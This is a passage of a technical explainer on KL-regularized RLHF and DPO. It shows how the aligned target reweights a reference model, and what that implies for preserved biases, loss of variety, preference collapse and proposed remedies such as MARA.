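# What an aligned language model inherits when its target is a reweighted base model

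## What does it mean to define an aligned model as a reweighted base model?

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y, and a chat user receives one response drawn from that distribution. Companies build their assistants in two stages. They first train a model to predict very large amounts of existing text, then train it further to make its answers helpful and harmless, which researchers call alignment. Several standard alignment methods take the distribution of an earlier model, multiply the probability of each response by a factor that grows with the response's quality, and rescale the results to sum to one. The earlier model is a prior in the statistical sense, so its knowledge, biases and rare harmful outputs may all pass into the assistant.

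### The ingredients

A model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Whole responses are simpler to think about for most purposes here.

Pretraining produces the base model by adjusting the model's weights until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of documents. Given "The capital of France is", the base model puts most of its probability on "Paris". It may well follow a bare exam question with another question rather than an answer, because web pages often list exam questions one after another. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses. If the examples pair "Summarize this email" with a good summary, training raises the probability of that summary and others like it.

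Good examples are expensive to write, and people find it easier to say which of two responses is better. Developers therefore collect comparisons and fit a reward model, which gives each response a score r(x,y). The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

If one summary scores two points above another, the formula gives an 88% chance that a rater prefers it. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves all predicted comparisons unchanged, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

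The last ingredient is KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y)·log( p(y)/q(y) ).

The KL divergence of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time from a fair coin is 0.37 nats. Swapping the two coins gives 0.51 nats, so the order of the arguments matters.

### The objective and its optimum

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in its KL-regularized form, trains a model π to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model π0. For each prompt it maximizes

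J(π) = E[ r(x,y) ] − β·KL( π(·|x) ‖ π0(·|x) ),

where the average runs over responses drawn from π, and β sets the price of moving away from π0. To find the best possible π for a fixed prompt, write out the sums, add a multiplier λ for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) to zero:

r(x,y) − β·( log[ π(y|x)/π0(y|x) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives log π(y|x) = log π0(y|x) + r(x,y)/β + a constant that is the same for all responses. Exponentiate, choose the constant so that the total is one, and the optimum appears:

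π*(y|x) = π0(y|x)·exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π0(y|x)·exp( r(x,y)/β ).

This is the reweighted target. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) shows that it is the only optimum because the objective is strictly concave.

To see what β does, suppose a reference model has only three possible responses when asked why the sky is blue.

| Response | Reward | π0 | π* at β = 10 | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.25 |
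|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No idea" | 0 | 70% | 67.5% | 40.0% | 0.4% |
| One-line answer | 1 | 25% | 26.6% | 38.9% | 8.4% |
| Full explanation | 2 | 5% | 5.9% | 21.1% | 91.2% |

At β = 10 the reward barely changes the probabilities. At β = 1 the full explanation has become four times as likely, but "No idea" is still the most common answer because the base model gave it a much higher probability. At β = 0.25 the reward almost entirely determines the probabilities.

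The same algebra yields something stronger than the location of the optimum. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x,y) = β·log[ π*(y|x)/π0(y|x) ] + β·log Z(x), and substitute this into J. The π0 terms cancel, leaving

J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL( π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x) ).

The first term depends on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the model in training, so raising J is equivalent to shrinking the divergence from π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states that a model's score falls short of the best achievable score by β times its divergence from the target. In the example at β = 1, the best achievable score is 0.56. The untouched reference model scores 0.35, and a model that always gives the full explanation scores −1.00, because the KL penalty for abandoning 95% of the reference distribution is larger than the reward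 it gains. The divergence in this identity is measured from the target π*, whereas the KL penalty in the objective is measured from the reference model, where training started.

### Why reward alone collapses

Without the KL penalty, the objective is just expected reward, which is linear in the probabilities. Moving probability from a lower-scoring response to a higher-scoring one therefore always helps, until the top response has all of it or the responses tied for the top share it in some way. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They note that it would happen even if the model explored every possible text or trained on a perfect reward. They cite symptoms from translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation, where training on reward alone made outputs less fluent and more repetitive.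 *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same diagnosis and adds that the KL term only counteracts the objective's continuing push toward collapse, so developers have to tune it carefully.

Collapse may not always be bad. Someone who asks for a translation wants the best one, and a model that always returned it would seem to have done its job. One could argue that if variety matters, it should be part of the reward. Korbak and colleagues concede part of this for tasks such as translation and summarization, but give two replies. First, a model with a full distribution over answers carries usable information about its own uncertainty, which a collapsed model has lost. Second, a language model's single most probable output is often poor, so methods that use the whole distribution do better, for instance by sampling several solutions and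 taking the most common answer. These replies concern the usefulness of keeping a distribution, and neither establishes that the reference distribution is the right one to stay close to. The case for a single best action is also stronger for a system that acts in the world than for one that writes text.

### Prior, evidence, posterior

Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling. The formula for π* has the same form. Korbak and colleagues propose reading the reference model π0 as the prior, the factor exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior.

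They introduce a yes-or-no variable O, where O = 1 means roughly "this response is as it should be", and set the probability of O = 1 given a response to exp(r), taking β as 1. Suppose r is the logarithm of the probability that a response is inoffensive. Then π* is the distribution of the reference model's responses given that they are inoffensive, and Z is the probability that a random response from the reference model is inoffensive. By the identity above, KL-regularized RLHF is a form of variational inference, a procedure statisticians often use when they cannot compute a posterior exactly. They search a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the posterior in KL divergence. In RLHF, the family consists of the distributions a neural network can produce with different weights.

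The construction comes from control theory. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes it for an agent that chooses actions to move through a series of states, and traces it to work by Todorov, Ziebart, Kappen and Toussaint. Each time step has an optimality variable, whose probability of being 1 is the exponential of the reward at that step. This definition, which Levine admits may look "peculiar and arbitrary" at first, is justified by its consequence. Given that every step is optimal, the probability of a sequence of states and actions is proportional to its probability under the environment's dynamics times the exponential of its total reward.

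Levine warns that when the environment is random, exact conditioning produces an over-optimistic agent, because assuming that everything went well partly means assuming good luck. This problem mostly doesn't arise for language models, because when a model writes a response on its own, appending a token always has the same effect. It returns when search results or a user's replies enter the text midway. Levine also starts from a uniform prior over actions and remarks that any other prior can be absorbed into the reward. For language models, this means π* is also the posterior from a uniform prior over all strings with the reward r + β·log π0. The mathematics alone therefore doesn't determine which factor is the prior. It makes sense to call the reference model the prior because it exists before anyone collects feedback and contains nearly everything that makes the output readable.

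### Conditioning on a yes-or-no fact

The second source of this definition is work on controlled text generation. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) starts with requirements instead of rewards. For example, a developer might want every output to be about sports and half of the outputs to mention a female character. Many distributions satisfy such requirements, so the method selects the one with the smallest KL divergence from the pretrained model, to preserve that model's command of language. The solution is again the pretrained distribution times an exponential factor, but the requirements determine the weights in the exponent. The method finds these weights by drawing samples from the pretrained model, reweighting them, and adjusting the weights until the weighted averages match the requirements.

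When every requirement applies to each output separately, the exponential disappears and a plain filter remains. Let b(y) = 1 if the response contains no curse word and b(y) = 0 if it does. Then

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x)·b(y) / Z(x),

which is the base model given that no curse word appears, in the ordinary sense of conditional probability. (Korbak and colleagues use the same example, but their paper prints the indicator the wrong way round, with 1 for texts that contain a curse. Taken at face value, that would define a model that always swears.) If 2% of the reference model's responses contain a curse, Z is 0.98. Each cursing response drops to probability zero, and each clean one rises by the same factor, 1/0.98, or about 2%.

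Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, apply the filter to mathematical proofs, with b(y) = 1 when an automatic checker accepts the proof. They also show that if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the soft version approaches the hard one as β shrinks toward zero, and correct answers keep the relative frequencies they had in the base model. This guarantee no longer holds when β is exactly zero, a setting that some developers use. Every distribution over correct answers then has the same expected reward, whether it spreads across a thousand proofs or repeats one, so nothing in the objective favors the base model's mixture.

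Conditioning of this kind is the simplest case of reweighting a base model, because the evidence is a fact about the response, its probability given the response is 0 or 1, and there is no β to choose.

### Choosing a target and reaching it

Khalifa and colleagues stress that writing down the target distribution is easier than sampling from it. One can state π* in a line and compare the probabilities it gives any two responses, but still have no way to sample from it. Korbak and colleagues make this a general principle by separating modelling from inference, terms they borrow from probabilistic programming. Modelling means deciding which distribution the assistant should have, and inference means getting samples from that distribution or one close to it.

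Very different procedures can then share a target. RLHF trains a network toward π*, although usually no setting of the weights reproduces it exactly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same formula but trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For the curse-word filter, we can also sample from π* without any training, by drawing responses from π0 until one contains no curse.

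The separation also lets us sort failures by cause. An assistant may behave badly because the reward misses something people care about, in which case even a perfect approximation of π* would behave badly, or because training fell short of a good target. Kruszewski and colleagues give an example of the second. Models trained on checkable answers tend to lose variety, even though the filtered target keeps every correct solution. They attribute this loss to the direction of the divergence. KL(π‖π*) grows sharply when the trained model puts probability where the target has almost none, but stays fairly low when the model ignores whole families of good answers. The reverse, KL(π*‖π), which Khalifa and colleagues used, penalizes such omissions heavily but lets more bad answers through.

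Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for the problem. They argue that reward maximization without a KL term degenerates, while minimizing divergence from a target works well even in forms that are not reinforcement learning, so the divergence must account for the success of RLHF. The claim about reward maximization is solid, but the rest of the argument is weaker because the methods they cite still need someone to specify which outputs are good. Those methods put that information in the definition of the target instead of the reward. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the Bayesian view does not predict a result from experimenters at Anthropic, who found that reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The theory also offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

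### Where the Bayesian reading is loose

When a learned reward replaces a yes-or-no fact, the analogy with Bayes' rule weakens at several points, beginning with the evidence. A probability cannot exceed 1, so exp(r/β) can be a probability only if r never rises above zero. Korbak and colleagues assume this, but real reward models have no such limit. Subtracting the highest score for the prompt from all the others seems to fix this, and it leaves π* unchanged because Z(x) absorbs the shift. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) make this shift in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, and note that the Bayesian reading remains informal when the reward has no upper bound.

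The shift makes the number a valid probability, but not the probability of anything anyone observed. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) worked out what a true posterior would require. To sample responses conditional on their being good, we need the reward to be the logarithm of the probability that a response is good, which a Bradley-Terry score is not. Suppose "good" means beating a fixed reference response, and two candidates beat it 99% and 99.9% of the time. A rater would hardly notice the difference. Yet with β = 1 the raw scores multiply the odds of the second candidate against the first by about 10, where correct conditioning would multiply them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues therefore replace r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of the reference response. When they trained a small version of Google's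 PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless, the corrected reward gave better results at every level of KL divergence they tried. The choice of "likelihood" is thus a modelling decision with measurable effects, and standard RLHF uses the raw score by default. Fan uses the more careful terms "pseudo-likelihood" and "generalized Bayes update".

Taking the probabilities literally can even favor responses whose scores are uncertain, the opposite of what a developer worried about errors in the reward model wants. If a response's score has mean μ and variance σ², Hahami and colleagues derive that properly averaging over the uncertainty gives an effective reward of μ + σ²/(2β) in the Gaussian case. They obtain a penalty for uncertainty, μ − σ²/(2β), only by replacing the Bayesian argument with a worst-case one.

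The parameter β adjusts the strength of the evidence, which Bayes' rule has no parameter for. If p is the probability that a response is good, the target with a general β multiplies π0 by p raised to the power 1/β. Setting β to 0.1 therefore weights each response as if ten independent judges had all approved it. Developers choose the value by trial. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained at several penalty strengths and compared the results. In the method of Khalifa and colleagues, a stated requirement, such as that half of all outputs have some property, fixes the corresponding weight, whereas in RLHF only the developer's judgment fixes β.

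The ambiguity that matters most for inheritance is which model counts as the prior. Zhao notes that the reference model is usually an SFT model, not the base model that the word "prior" suggests. Wang and colleagues, for example, started with an instruction-tuned model, fine-tuned it again on the responses that raters preferred, and called the result π0. Fine-tuning is not a reweighting of the kind derived above. As Fan explains, it pulls the model toward the distribution of whoever wrote the examples, and its loss has no term for distance from the base model. The formula relates the aligned model π* only to π0, so it can only help determine which properties of π0 remain in π*. Any claim about the base model needs separate evidence that the property in question survived SFT.

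## What does the formula say will survive the reweighting?

Divide the target probability of one response by that of another and the normalizing factor Z(x) cancels, because both share it. For two responses a and b to the same prompt,

π*(a|x)/π*(b|x) = [ π0(a|x)/π0(b|x) ]·exp( (r(x,a) − r(x,b))/β ).

In the target, the odds between two responses equal their odds in the reference model times a factor that depends only on the difference in their rewards. This rule determines what the target keeps from the reference model and what it loses.

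Suppose someone asks for a headache remedy and the reference model has four possible answers. Answer A recommends an ordinary painkiller at the right dose. Answer B, which is just as good but less common, suggests an hour's rest in a dark room. Answer C is fluent but useless, and recommends a copper bracelet. Answer D recommends a dangerous overdose.

| Response | Reward | π0 | π* at β = 0.5 | π* at β = 0.1 |
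|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good, common | 1 | 0.50 | 0.868 | 0.980 |
| B: good, uncommon | 1 | 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| C: fluent, flawed | 0 | 0.489999 | 0.115 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| D: harmful | −1 | 0.000001 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The rule depends on the rewards and β only through their ratio. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a β value such as 0.1 means little unless one also knows how much the rewards vary.

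### What the rule preserves

A response with zero probability in the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, because the formula multiplies by π0. Exact zeros are rare, since a language model's output layer gives every token some probability. In practice, though, a response can be so improbable that training never samples it, and then its reward has no effect. For example, a training run that draws ten thousand answers to the headache question has about a 1% chance of drawing D even once.

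A and B earn the same reward, so the exponential factor between them is 1 and their odds stay at 50 to 1 at every β. Lowering β still reduces the distribution's entropy, a measure of variety, from 0.74 nats in the reference model to 0.10 at β = 0.1, but only because it removes C. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) draws the same distinction and warns against reading falling entropy as lost variety among correct answers.

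The rule also covers groups of responses. "Rest in a dark room" has thousands of possible wordings, and if they all earn the same reward, their combined probability obeys the same formula. With pass/fail rewards the groups are simply the correct and incorrect answers. If the reference model is right with probability A₁ and the target with probability μ, then

μ/(1 − μ) = [ A₁/(1 − A₁) ]·exp(1/β).

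*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proposes that developers choose μ, the fraction of the time the target is right, and calculate β from it. For a target that is right 99% of the time, β is about 0.22 if the reference model is right half the time and about 0.11 if it is right 1% of the time.

The rule limits how far a bad response can fall. If all rewards for a prompt lie between 0 and R, the factor exp(r/β) is at least 1 and Z(x) is at most exp(R/β), so

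π*(y|x) ≥ π0(y|x)·exp(−R/β).

In the example, the rewards span two points, so the floor for D's probability is 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ when β is 0.5. Its actual probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, so if a billion people asked, about 32 would get the overdose. When β is 0.1, the floor is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and D has vanished in practice. The formula never removes a harmful response completely, but whether anyone will receive it depends on the size of the reward gap relative to β.

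*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same property to argue that a KL penalty prevents collapse, since every response that starts with a nonzero probability keeps a nonzero probability. That is correct if "collapse" means a probability of exactly zero, but the theorem still allows a response's probability to fall to 10⁻¹⁵.

The floor for D assumed that the reward model penalized the overdose. If the raters did not know the safe dose and the reward model gave D a score of 1, D's probability at β = 0.1 would instead rise from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.96 × 10⁻⁶. The probability lost by C goes to all top-scoring responses, which would now include D, in proportion to their prior probabilities. Adjusting β would not change D's probability relative to A's, because β only scales reward differences and the two responses would have the same reward.

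The size of this effect depends on how often the reference model already gave top-scoring responses. The probability of a top-scoring response can grow by a factor of at most 1 divided by the combined prior probability of all such responses, here 1/0.51, or 1.96. If top-scoring responses had made up only 1% of the reference model's output, a flaw hidden among them could have become a hundred times more common. Even then, its share of the top-scoring responses would not have changed. If 5% of a reference model's clear and helpful medical answers contain an outdated dose that raters cannot spot, 5% of the target's clear and helpful medical answers will too.

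### When a narrow distribution is the correct solution

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (ICLR 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that even perfect training would often produce a narrow distribution, because the optimum itself is narrow. In those cases, a better optimizer would only reach that distribution more reliably. Researchers have often seen reinforcement learning make language models less varied, and have usually blamed poor exploration or badly chosen settings.

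One cause is the exponential in the formula. If two responses are equally likely in the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which developers commonly use, the target makes the higher-reward one about 10⁴³ times as likely. A reward model rarely gives two good essays exactly the same score, so at such settings a difference that no reader would notice determines which essay survives. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes the same sharpening in image generators.

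The other cause is that the formula preserves the odds between equally good answers. Tasks with checkable answers usually give every correct answer a reward of 1, so a correct answer that was rare compared with the others stays that way. GX-Chen and colleagues also count this as collapse, because they call a target diverse only if all high-reward responses have a high probability. The headache example fails that standard at every β. But "designed to mode collapse" is a harsh description of the formula. The reference model was already narrow, and the objective kept the proportions among good answers while raising B from 1% to 2%.

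When both the rewards and the prior probabilities differ, β decides which response wins. Two responses are equally likely in the target when

β = (r₂ − r₁) / ( log π0(y₁) − log π0(y₂) ).

In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, GX-Chen and colleagues set up two peaks, with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. By the equation, the two peaks should be equally likely at β ≈ 0.13. As predicted, the optimized distribution favored the peak with higher prior probability at β = 0.15 and the one with higher reward at β = 0.10. Between two such responses, a developer who lowers β favors higher reward over higher prior probability, and both responses remain common only near the β where they are equally likely.

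Equally rewarded responses keep their prior odds under either direction of the KL penalty, even though statisticians associate KL(π‖π0) with seeking a single peak and KL(π0‖π) with covering them all. GX-Chen and colleagues derived the optimum for KL(π0‖π) as β·π0(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ exceeds the highest reward and is set so that the probabilities sum to one. The rule about zeros has one exception under this penalty. If a response outside the reference model's support has a higher reward than every response inside it, the optimum can give that response some probability, because responses outside the support add nothing to the penalty.

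The optimum also concentrates on one strategy more slowly under the reversed penalty as the reward gap between strategies grows. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a sufficient gap, which is 50 times β for a strategy to go from 50% to 99%. Under the standard penalty, the odds rule requires a gap of only 4.6 times β. At β = 0.001, even the larger gap is only 0.05.

### Preference collapse

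When responses express opinions, preserving the reference model's odds can make the aligned model misrepresent what people prefer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the idea that if 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, a model asked to recommend a fruit should say apples 70% of the time. If a reward model has learned this preference perfectly and β is 1, the odds rule implies that the aligned model's odds between any two responses equal the raters' odds times the reference model's. If the reference model already favors apples 90 to 10, the aligned model recommends them about 95% of the time. If it favors oranges 90 to 10, the aligned model recommends apples only about 21% of the time, although most people prefer them.

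Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias because it remains even when the reward model is perfect. Stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and a penalty based on another divergence from the same general family still leaves π0 as a multiplier in the formula. Tuning β doesn't always correct the bias either. If the reference model starts at 90 to 10 in favor of apples, any positive β moves the odds even further away from 70 to 30.

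In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference model gives one side almost no probability and the minority view disappears. To see how common this is, they sampled two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two openly available models, and compared the probabilities. The reference models very often put nearly all the probability on one of the two responses, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread.

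That measurement probably exaggerates the problem. Token probabilities multiply, so a long response is usually far less likely than a short one, even if both express the same view. Xiao and colleagues themselves suggest length as a possible explanation. For minority opinions, the relevant quantity is the combined probability of all the ways to express each view, which a comparison of two individual texts cannot measure. The algebra holds for whole views as well as for single texts, but these experiments do not measure how strongly reference models favor some views over others.

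### Drift that the target does not explain

One of the experiments by GX-Chen and colleagues produced more collapse than their theory predicts. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave either answer a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. The odds rule predicts that the ratio of 1s to 2s among valid answers should have stayed the same. Instead, all but one of the standard runs, across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model favored.

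Sinha, Elango and Liu offer an explanation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They study a model that picks among a fixed set of outcomes and climbs the gradient of expected reward. Let pᵢ be the current probability of outcome i, and aᵢ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. They show that

d/dt log( pᵢ/pⱼ ) = pᵢ·aᵢ − pⱼ·aⱼ.

Each outcome's advantage is multiplied by the outcome's probability. Two equally good outcomes have equal advantages, but the model samples the more common one more often and so reinforces it more, which makes it even more common.

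In the headache example, with no KL penalty and D left out, the equation raises the odds of A to B from 50:1 to roughly 480:1 by the time C has fallen to 1%, and to around 4,800:1 when C reaches 0.01%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that probability ratios diverge exponentially and collapse is inevitable. For equal rewards, this overstates the speed, because once almost every sampled answer is good, all the advantages are close to zero and the drift becomes very slow. Most of the damage in this example happens while the model is still learning to avoid C.

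A grid experiment illustrates the effect. Two endpoints earn the same reward, but 35 paths lead to one and only 7 to the other. The agent was trained with GRPO, a widely used method that scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts. It found both endpoints early but ended up going to the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time, even with a bonus for randomness.

With a KL penalty, the exact optimum still has A and B at 50 to 1, so in principle the penalty should eventually undo the drift. But the penalty is weak at small β and real training runs are short, so training may end before that happens.

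Dymetman's explanation concerns what the network can represent rather than the path that training takes. With pass/fail rewards, the target approaches the filtered reference model as β shrinks, but a real network can usually only approximate that target, so training must settle on an imperfect candidate. Dymetman compares two candidates in a toy case with five possible outputs, three of which are correct. The first is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in nearly their original proportions. The second is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. From the numbers given, the second scores better on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064. In this example, lowering β moves the best achievable model away from the filtered reference model, even though the ideal target moves closer to it.

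Both explanations may well be true, and the experiment with 1s and 2s cannot distinguish between them. But a network that only has to choose between two numbers should have no trouble representing a mixture, which favors Sinha and colleagues' explanation in that case. Together, these results show two causes of lost variety. The target itself is narrow when good answers earn slightly different rewards and β is small, but when they earn exactly the same reward, the loss of variety among them comes from training.

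### Redesigning the target

If the target is the problem, one can choose another. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation, or MARA, which raises the reward of good but improbable responses. The developer sets a threshold for "good", and the algorithm picks as an anchor z the good response that the reference model considers most likely. Every good response y then receives the reward

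r(z) + β·log[ π0(z)/π0(y) ].

Rarer responses get larger bonuses. With A as the anchor and β = 0.1, B's reward rises from 1 to 1.39. Substituting the new reward into the formula for π* cancels π0(y) for the good responses, making them all equally likely. Responses below the threshold keep their usual weights.

In the experiment with 1s and 2s, the model learned in many MARA runs to produce both numbers about equally often without losing accuracy. The gains on open-ended questions were smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on real user conversations and counted how many distinct answers it gave in ten attempts. The untrained model averaged 4.01, GRPO 3.96, MARA with the standard penalty 4.14 and MARA with the reversed penalty 4.62, each with a standard error of about 0.25. Standard training with GRPO had lost almost nothing on this measure, and only the reversed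 version of MARA gained much. Both versions of MARA scored higher than GRPO on a separate reward model, but neither recovered the variety of the untrained model on a measure based on differences in meaning. In a drug-design task, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the existing method (6,834 against 6,569), but they were no more varied in structure.

Xiao and colleagues remove the prior. They looked for a penalty that makes the optimal model reproduce the raters' preferences, with π(y|x) proportional to exp(r(x,y)), and proved that the penalty must be −log π(y|x), up to terms that do not affect the optimum. On average, this penalty is the entropy of the model's responses, with a fixed weight of 1.

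The method failed on text when applied literally. OPT-1.3B trained this way produced unnatural sentences with a perplexity of 2,344, against about 7 for standard RLHF (perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and fluent writing usually has low perplexity). Almost all possible strings of tokens are nonsense. The reference model had given these strings low probability, but a reward model trained only on sensible text does not reliably score them low enough to do the same.

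The version that Xiao and colleagues recommend therefore brings the prior back as a filter. It matches preferences only where the reference model's probability exceeds a threshold, and applies the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. They measured the remaining mismatch as the KL divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's on pairs of responses. In the comparisons they highlight, this mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The trained models had lower entropy than those from standard RLHF, so the closer match did not make their output more varied overall. Xiao and colleagues admit that their criterion for natural text is somewhat arbitrary.

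Sinha and colleagues change the learning signal instead. They divide each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears in the current group of samples, which cancels the factor pᵢ in their equation. Without a KL penalty, each outcome's probability then converges to a value proportional to its reward. They tested this on puzzles with a known, finite list of valid solutions and measured the share that the trained model could produce. Replacing GRPO with their method raised this share from 16% to 44% in inferring causal graphs, from 32% to 90% in reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% in finding logical rules.

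These are the largest gains from any of the three remedies, but the tasks suit the method unusually well because a program can recognize when two answers are the same solution and count them. In free text, nearly every response is unique, so each would have the same frequency and the correction would do nothing unless someone first grouped the responses by kind.

The headache example shows what each redesign does to the harmful answer. The table also includes an entropy bonus with weight η, a common way to encourage variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this bonus flattens the prior by raising π0 to the power β/(β + η).

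| Target | A | B | C | D | D if its reward is wrongly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, β = 0.1 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Entropy bonus, β = η = 0.05 | 0.876 | 0.124 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.001 |
| MARA, β = 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.333 |
| Preference matching, no filter | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.147 | 0.054 | 0.297 |
| Preference matching, filter between D and B | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
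| Proportional to reward, all rewards raised by 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.286 |

When the reward is right, MARA works as intended. If the reward model wrongly scores the overdose (D) as good advice, the MARA target recommends it a third of the time, although the reference model did so once in a million. The low prior was the only remaining evidence against D, and MARA gives a bonus for a low prior. In practice, training might never sample such a rare response, so this optimum is a worst case. Unfiltered preference matching gives D more than 5% even with the correct reward. The filter fixes this only because D happens to be rarer than B, and harmful answers are not guaranteed to be rarer than unusual good ones.

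The target in the last row is proportional to reward, which can't be negative, so the table adds 1 to each reward. Adding 2 instead would give different probabilities. This dependence is harmless when a program awards 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, but a reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, so the probabilities would be partly arbitrary too.

Researchers also disagree about what the mixture of good answers should be. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) pushes correct answers toward equal probability, as MARA does. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* proposes a KL penalty that applies only within the set of correct answers, so the model is penalized for changing the mixture of correct answers but not for abandoning wrong ones.

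Whether equal probability is neutral depends on what one counts. If every acceptable text is equally likely, an idea with a thousand wordings gets a thousand times the probability of an idea with one, and long answers get most of the probability because there are so many more of them. Preserving the prior odds avoids this, but it also keeps whatever made the reference model give higher probability to one acceptable text than to another. For proofs and molecules, where a program can check each result, spreading probability over rare solutions is easy and often useful. For advice to the public, spreading probability this way depends on the reward model detecting every serious flaw in answers that the reference model almost never gave, and which raters have therefore rarely seen.

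## How far do RLHF and DPO reach the target they are derived from?

RLHF adjusts the network's weights by trial and error on the model's own responses to bring it close to π*, whereas DPO fits the formula for π* directly to a fixed set of human comparisons. Both would reach π* under ideal conditions. In practice they miss it in different ways, and DPO can move the model far from the reference model on responses that nobody compared.

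### One round of RLHF

The developer begins with a reference model π0 and a reward model, and makes a copy π of the reference model to train. The copy then goes through the same steps thousands of times:

1. The copy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model gives each response a score r(x,y).
3. The algorithm subtracts the KL penalty, which leaves r(x,y) − β·log[ π(y|x)/π0(y|x) ].
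4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that responses with above-average penalized scores become more likely and the rest become less likely.

If a response scores 1.2 and the copy is now ten times as likely as the reference model to give it, then at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23, which leaves a score of 0.97 after the penalty. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the best-known algorithm for this, trains a second network to predict the average score and limits how far one update can move the probabilities. GRPO uses the average score of a group of responses instead of that second network.

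This procedure is aimed at the target π* because its updates average out to zero there. When the policy equals π*, the penalized score in the third step is β·log Z(x) for every response, so no response scores above the average.

### Why training stops short

Training settings that don't appear in the formula can greatly affect the result. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained CodeLlama-34B, an open code-writing model, on programming problems with a reward for passing all the tests. The SFT model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. A basic version of PPO with batches of 64 reduced this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%. Neither change alters π*, so the basic version must have fallen far short of the optimum of its own objective.

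The best run, at 44.4%, did alter π*, because its reference model slowly followed the model in training. Xu and colleagues worried that a fixed reference would hold the model back on hard tasks. The extreme form is to finish a round of training, make the result the new reference model, and start again. If each round reached its target exactly, k rounds would produce a distribution proportional to π0·exp(k·r/β), the same as a single round with β divided by k. Ten rounds at β = 1 would therefore give the same result as one round at β = 0.1, and the original model's influence would shrink accordingly.

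RLHF also learns only from responses the model itself writes. A kind of answer that the model gives 1% of the time is missing from about 53% of batches of 64 responses. The updates are still right on average, but any single batch may push the model as if that kind of answer did not exist. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* analyzes this "old-mode starvation" in a simplified model with one old behavior and one new one. It remedies this by mixing saved examples of the old behavior into each batch, with weights that leave the average update unchanged.

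Finally, the network may be unable to represent π* at all, and training then settles on a compromise like the one in Dymetman's example.

### Estimating the KL penalty

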